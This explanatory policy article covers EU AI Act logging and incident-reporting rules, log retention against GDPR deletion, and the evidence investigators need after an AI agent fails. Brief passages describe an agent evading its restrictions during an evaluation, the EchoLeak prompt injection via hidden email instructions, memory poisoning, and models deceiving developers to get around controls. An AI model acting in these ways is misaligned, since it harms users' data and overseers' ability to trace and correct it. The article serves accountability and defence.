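Identifiers can still help when a legitimate company loses control of an agent, as in the attack on Hugging Face that came from an OpenAI evaluation. An agent that evades its restrictions might leave out its identifier, so a company running risky tests should have its network equipment add the identifier to all outgoing traffic. This doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, but it would fail if the agent reached the internet by another route.

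## The EU AI Act's logging rules and what an incident report must identify

The Internet-Drafts are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act will require some companies to log what their AI systems do and to report serious incidents. The Act doesn't expressly require the logs to name each model, tool and version. Companies can usually delete the logs after six months, which may be before anyone asks for them.

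The logging rules cover only high-risk systems. Refunds are not on the Act's list of sensitive uses, so the rules probably don't cover the refund agent. They probably don't cover a coding agent like Kiro either. Hiring is on the list, and an agent that scores applicants is profiling them, so its maker can't use the exemption for systems that don't materially influence a decision.

Suppose a software company sells a hiring agent to a delivery firm. The agent runs on a language model that the software company rents from a model company. It also uses a fourth company's CV reader, which turns each CV into a list of jobs and dates. Under the Act, the software company is the "provider" of the hiring system and the delivery firm is its "deployer".

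### What Article 12 requires

High-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*, which reproduces the legal text. The logs have to support a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose, by recording events relevant to three tasks:

- identifying situations in which the system may become a risk to people's health, safety or rights, or may undergo a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the original compliance check did not foresee
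- the provider's monitoring of the system after selling it
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use

None of this mentions a model, a tool or a version. An entry such as "10 January, 14:02, application 8812, score 41, rejected" might comply. From such entries, the software company could notice a sudden rise in rejections but couldn't tell whether the model or the CV reader had caused it.

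Article 12 lists compulsory log fields only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. These logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Even this list does not include the version of the recognition software.

The lawmakers evidently listed fields where they wanted to, which suggests they left the choice to providers everywhere else. But there is a reasonable argument for a stricter reading. Replacing the language model could be a substantial modification, so a log that can't show the replacement may fail at the first task. And if an agent chooses among several models for each request, it's hard to see how anyone could trace its behaviour without the model's name on every call. The short entry is probably enough for a single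 fixed program and too little for an agent that switches models, but no court can test this until the rules apply.

The Act does require a provider's technical documentation to give the version of the system, the versions of relevant software, and any pre-trained models or outside tools that went into it. The provider must keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on sale. An investigator could therefore look up which model the hiring agent was meant to use on 10 January. That would show which model handled a particular request only if every request that day went to the same software. This was not true of Sonnet 4 on 31 August 2025, or of Fable 5 whenever a classifier sent a request to Opus 4.8.

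A technical standard could specify the missing fields. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been writing one for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. In 2025 it was a draft international standard, the stage at which national bodies vote and comment. Publication alone wouldn't settle what EU law requires, because a company is legally presumed to comply only if it follows a harmonised European standard listed in the EU's Official Journal.

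### When the rules start

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, confirms the postponed dates for the duties on high-risk systems, including those in Articles 12, 19 and 26. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Most of them were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending law attributes the delay to late standards and to countries that had not set up their supervisory authorities in time.

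Article 73, on reporting serious incidents, is in a different chapter, and the amendment didn't postpone it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on incident reports for AI agents that attackers have compromised, gives 2 August 2026 as Article 73's starting date. But the article applies to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define "high-risk" are among those postponed, so it's unclear whether anyone has to report an incident under it before December 2027.

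Many systems will be exempt for longer. If the software company had first sold its hiring agent in November 2027, the Act's duties for high-risk systems would apply only after a significant change to the agent's design. Copies sold later would also be exempt as long as the design stayed the same. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Someone may have to decide whether replacing the language model counts as a significant change, and would need a dated history of the agent's versions to do so. Companies with the poorest records could find it easiest to argue that nothing significant had changed.

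### Who keeps the logs

According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months "to the extent such logs are under their control". Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires, so a lender may have to keep its logs for longer.

In the hiring example, the six-month rule covers the logs that the software company and the delivery firm hold. It doesn't cover the model company's own logs, because the model company is a supplier to this system, not its provider or deployer, and nobody else controls those logs. The model company could delete the agent's requests and the model's answers after 30 days. The software company can save its own copy of both, but it can't see which servers handled a request or what software they ran.

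Article 25 may help, because it requires providers to have a written agreement with the suppliers of their models, tools and services that specifies the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The July amendment allows fines for breaking this rule. A software company could use the agreement to ask for a code identifying the serving software, and for notice before the supplier changes it. The rule exempts tools released to the public under free, open-source licences, so it wouldn't cover many npm packages.

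### Reporting a serious incident

An incident is serious under the Act if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- serious harm to property or the environment
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights

Discrimination in hiring could come under the last of these. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the AI system and the incident. The report is usually due within 15 days of the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

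The causal link is between the incident and the AI system as a whole. Article 73 doesn't list what a report must contain, so "the hiring agent rejected parents returning from leave" might satisfy it without mentioning the CV reader. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning and clear accountability among the purposes of reporting. A quick report that names the product is enough for an early warning, but an authority has to know which component failed to hold the right company accountable.

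Article 73 lets the provider send an incomplete first report, but the provider must then investigate promptly. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, it must inform the authorities before making any change to the system during the investigation that could affect later analysis. This protects the software company's own code from such changes better than it protects the rented model and the CV reader, whose makers may be updating them for all their customers.

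If one company makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, it usually sends its incident reports to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority. The AI Office can order such a company to keep all the data needed to check its compliance, but the order can preserve only data that still exists when the AI Office sends it.

The duty also depends on harm. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that Article 73 does not cover a compromised agent until the compromise causes one of the listed harms. If an attacker plants false instructions in the hiring agent's memory in January and nobody is harmed until June, the provider has no duty to report the attack before then, even though the January logs are the most useful.

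### What investigators would need

Ezell and colleagues propose a fuller list of evidence, based on how aviation and other safety-critical industries study accidents. They divide the causes of an agent's failure into system, contextual and cognitive factors. The table applies their categories to the case of a rejected applicant who had taken parental leave.

| Kind of cause | What it includes | Possible cause here | Evidence to look for |
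|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training data, learning methods, standing instructions, scaffolding | The instructions tell the agent to mark down gaps between jobs | Instructions, change logs, scaffolding logs |
| Contextual | The task, the tools and the information supplied | The CV reader labels the leave "unemployed" | The CV, the tool's version and what it returned |
| Cognitive | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly | The model overlooks the words "parental leave" in a correct list | The model's reasoning and answers |

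Ezell and colleagues count the information that an agent receives as evidence of contextual causes but not of cognitive ones. That seems too narrow, because an investigator needs the list that the model read to show that it overlooked "parental leave". In the TraceElephant tests, removing the inputs also made the faulty step much harder to find. The framework has no obvious place for a person who approves the agent's action, such as the finance employee in the refund case, although the paper does not present its categories as exhaustive.

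EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and Microsoft fixed, illustrates the framework. An email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data. Public notices described the attack but don't show whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a request from its user or recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. These failures would need different fixes, and only the full log and the model's reasoning could help tell them apart.

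Because complete logs contain private data, Ezell and colleagues separate what goes into an incident report from what a company keeps and shows to investigators on request:

| Subject | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted or non-sensitive parts of the logs | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and identifiers |
| System | Exact model and system version, links to public documentation, settings such as randomness | Technical documentation, a change log for each version, and if necessary access to the code and the same model version |
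| Tools | Name, version, what the tool can do and which data it can reach | Each call and its result, errors, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after |

This scheme puts tool versions in the report itself, which is a clear improvement on anything in Articles 12 or 73. A copied version number can still be wrong, as with the postmark-mcp server that reported its version as 1.0.0, so a report should also include a hash of the installed package. Ezell and colleagues also suggest linking to archived copies of a tool's public documentation from the time of the incident, because the live page may have changed.

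Pustozerova and colleagues add items that matter more when somebody has attacked the agent. Their list, which two lead authors compiled with 23 experts, includes everything the agent read from and wrote to its memory, the whole chain of delegation, messages between agents, and the identity the agent used for each tool call. The list also separates what an agent could do from what it did, by covering both the tools available and the tools called, and both the autonomy in its design and its autonomy during the incident. This distinction would have helped with Kiro, since AWS described how Kiro normally asks for authorization but not whether it asked in December.

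Nobody has tested how much each item on the list helps an investigator. One item, the authentication tokens an agent used, looks risky to log because a thief who got the log could use any tokens that still worked. A hash would identify each token just as well, and a thief couldn't easily recover the token from it because these tokens are usually too long to guess.

Reports can also help attackers. Pustozerova and colleagues describe how someone could attack a system only to make the mandatory report reveal its owner's secrets. Someone who knows which fields a report contains could also design an attack that leaves no trace in them. This is a good reason to keep most of the evidence out of the report, but not a reason to delete it.

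### Evidence that expires before anyone asks

In this invented timeline, the software company launched its hiring agent after 2 December 2027, so the logging rules apply to it in full.

| Date in 2028 | What happens | What investigators lose |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | The CV reader labels an applicant's parental leave "unemployed", and the agent rejects her | Nothing yet |
| 24 January | The CV reader's maker replaces that version on its servers | The chance to run the old version again |
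| 9 February | The model company deletes the request and the answer after 30 days | The model company's copy |
| 10 July | The six-month minimum ends, and the software company and the delivery firm delete their logs | The list the model read, its answer and any record of the tool's version |
| 4 September | A lawyer shows the delivery firm that the agent has rejected many parents, and the firm tells the software company | |
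| 19 September | The report is due, 15 days later | |

Everyone in this example could have obeyed the logging and reporting rules. The software company could report on time that its agent had probably discriminated, but it couldn't establish whether the CV reader, the model or the standing instructions had caused the discrimination, so it might repair the wrong component.

A company counts the six months from the event but the 15 days from when it learns of the incident, so a shorter reporting deadline would not reduce the time between the event and its discovery. Six months would have been enough for postmark-mcp, which Koi exposed eight days after the first bad release, and for the Kiro outage, which the press reported after two months. It would not have been enough for Workday, where Mobley sued in 2023 and the disputed period goes back to September 2020. Pustozerova and colleagues also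 worry about attackers who plant false information gradually, since six months may pass before anyone recognises the attack.

American deadlines have the same limit. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. Both laws are aimed at much rarer events than discrimination by a hiring tool. California's definition includes a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that increases the risk of catastrophe. California's reporting form must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model, but it doesn't have to ask for the model's version.

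The EU has a separate reporting schedule for the most capable general-purpose models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, their developers have two to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. They must then provide updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A draft of the EU's code of practice for these developers, which Ezell and colleagues quote, called for the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable", so a company that keeps few records could meet that standard with a very short account.

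A company's logs may expire while it prepares an incident report. The next table shows how late, in days after the event, a company can discover an incident and still have its logs for the whole reporting period if it doesn't stop automatic deletion.

| Logs kept for | 15-day deadline (EU, California) | 72-hour deadline (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Never | Day 11 |
| 30 days | Day 15 | Day 27 |
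| Six months (about 183 days) | Day 168 | Day 180 |

So a company that keeps logs for 30 days and discovers an incident 20 days after it happened has ten days before the logs are deleted, even though its report isn't due for 15. It can avoid this by suspending deletion on the day it learns of the incident and asking its suppliers to do the same. This takes little effort, but companies should arrange it with their suppliers beforehand, since ten days is a short time to find the right person at a model company.

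### The duty to delete

Companies can't keep everything, because the hiring logs contain people's CVs. The GDPR requires them to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and gives people a right to have it erased, with exceptions for legal duties and legal claims. The AI Act leaves these rules in place, and its six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise.

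During the first six months, the delivery firm can usually refuse a request for deletion by citing its duty to keep logs. After that, it needs its own reason to keep them, such as a likely legal claim. Keeping CVs for three years is much harder to justify to a privacy regulator than deleting everything on the first permitted day. Deleting early also removes evidence that could be used against the firm. The rules therefore push a cautious company to keep logs for the minimum period, both to protect itself and to protect its applicants' privacy.

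The conflict is sharper in the July amendment, which allows providers, under strict conditions, to process especially sensitive data such as ethnicity or health to find and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period ends, whichever comes first. A software company that found and fixed its agent's bias against one ethnic group would then have to delete the data that revealed the problem. An applicant who complained later might have only the company's summary to rely on. The rule protects people from companies that hoard such data, but it would be better if companies had to give their analysis to someone independent, in a form that didn't identify anyone, before deleting the data.

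Limits on access can also slow an investigation, as Anthropic's privacy controls did when it was diagnosing the 2025 faults. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period if an investigation begins. They recommend a longer initial period for agents that make purchases or give financial advice. Anthropic already did something similar in 2025, when it kept inputs and outputs for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies.

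As in the refund case, the names and versions of the components contain little sensitive information, so the software company could store them with an application number for years and delete the CVs much sooner. In the timeline, it would then have known in September which version of the CV reader had run in January. It could have asked the maker for a copy of that version and tested it on invented CVs that included parental leave.

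### Keeping only hashes

Another option is to delete the log's contents and keep a hash of each item. A hash's value as evidence depends on whether anyone can still produce or guess the original.

| Item | Who may still have it | What its hash could show in September |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The software company, among its saved versions | Which saved version the agent used |
| The CV as uploaded | The applicant | Whether her file is the one the agent received |
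| The CV reader's list of jobs | Nobody, but the old version could produce it again | Whether that version, given that CV, produces exactly the same list |
| The score, from 0 to 100 | Nobody | The score itself |
| The model's written reasons | Nobody | Nothing about what they were |

If the software company runs the old CV reader on the applicant's file and the resulting list of jobs matches the recorded hash, the company has recovered what the model read, including the word "unemployed". If a newer version of the tool gave a different hash, the investigator couldn't tell whether the cause was an extra comma or a different career history. Hashes of the contents are therefore much more useful alongside a record of the tool's version and a saved copy of that version.

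An investigator can recover the score by trying all 101 possible values against the hash, as with short account numbers. This helps the investigation, but it also means that the company hasn't really deleted the score. A secret key would stop outsiders from recovering it, but not the company, so the hash usually remains personal data for the company. If the company destroys the key, nobody can check a score against the hash.

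As with the oven maker's signed records, the hashes are good evidence that nobody has altered the records only if someone outside the company has a copy of the hashes. The delivery firm could send each applicant a hash of her record with the result or, more usefully, a copy of the record itself. She could then keep the evidence for as long as she wanted, and the firm could delete its own copy with less concern about depriving her of it.

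A company can't recover the model's written reasons, or any other answer too long to guess, from a hash, and running the model again might produce a different answer. If a company has room to keep only a few items in full, they should include the model's answers and the tools' results.
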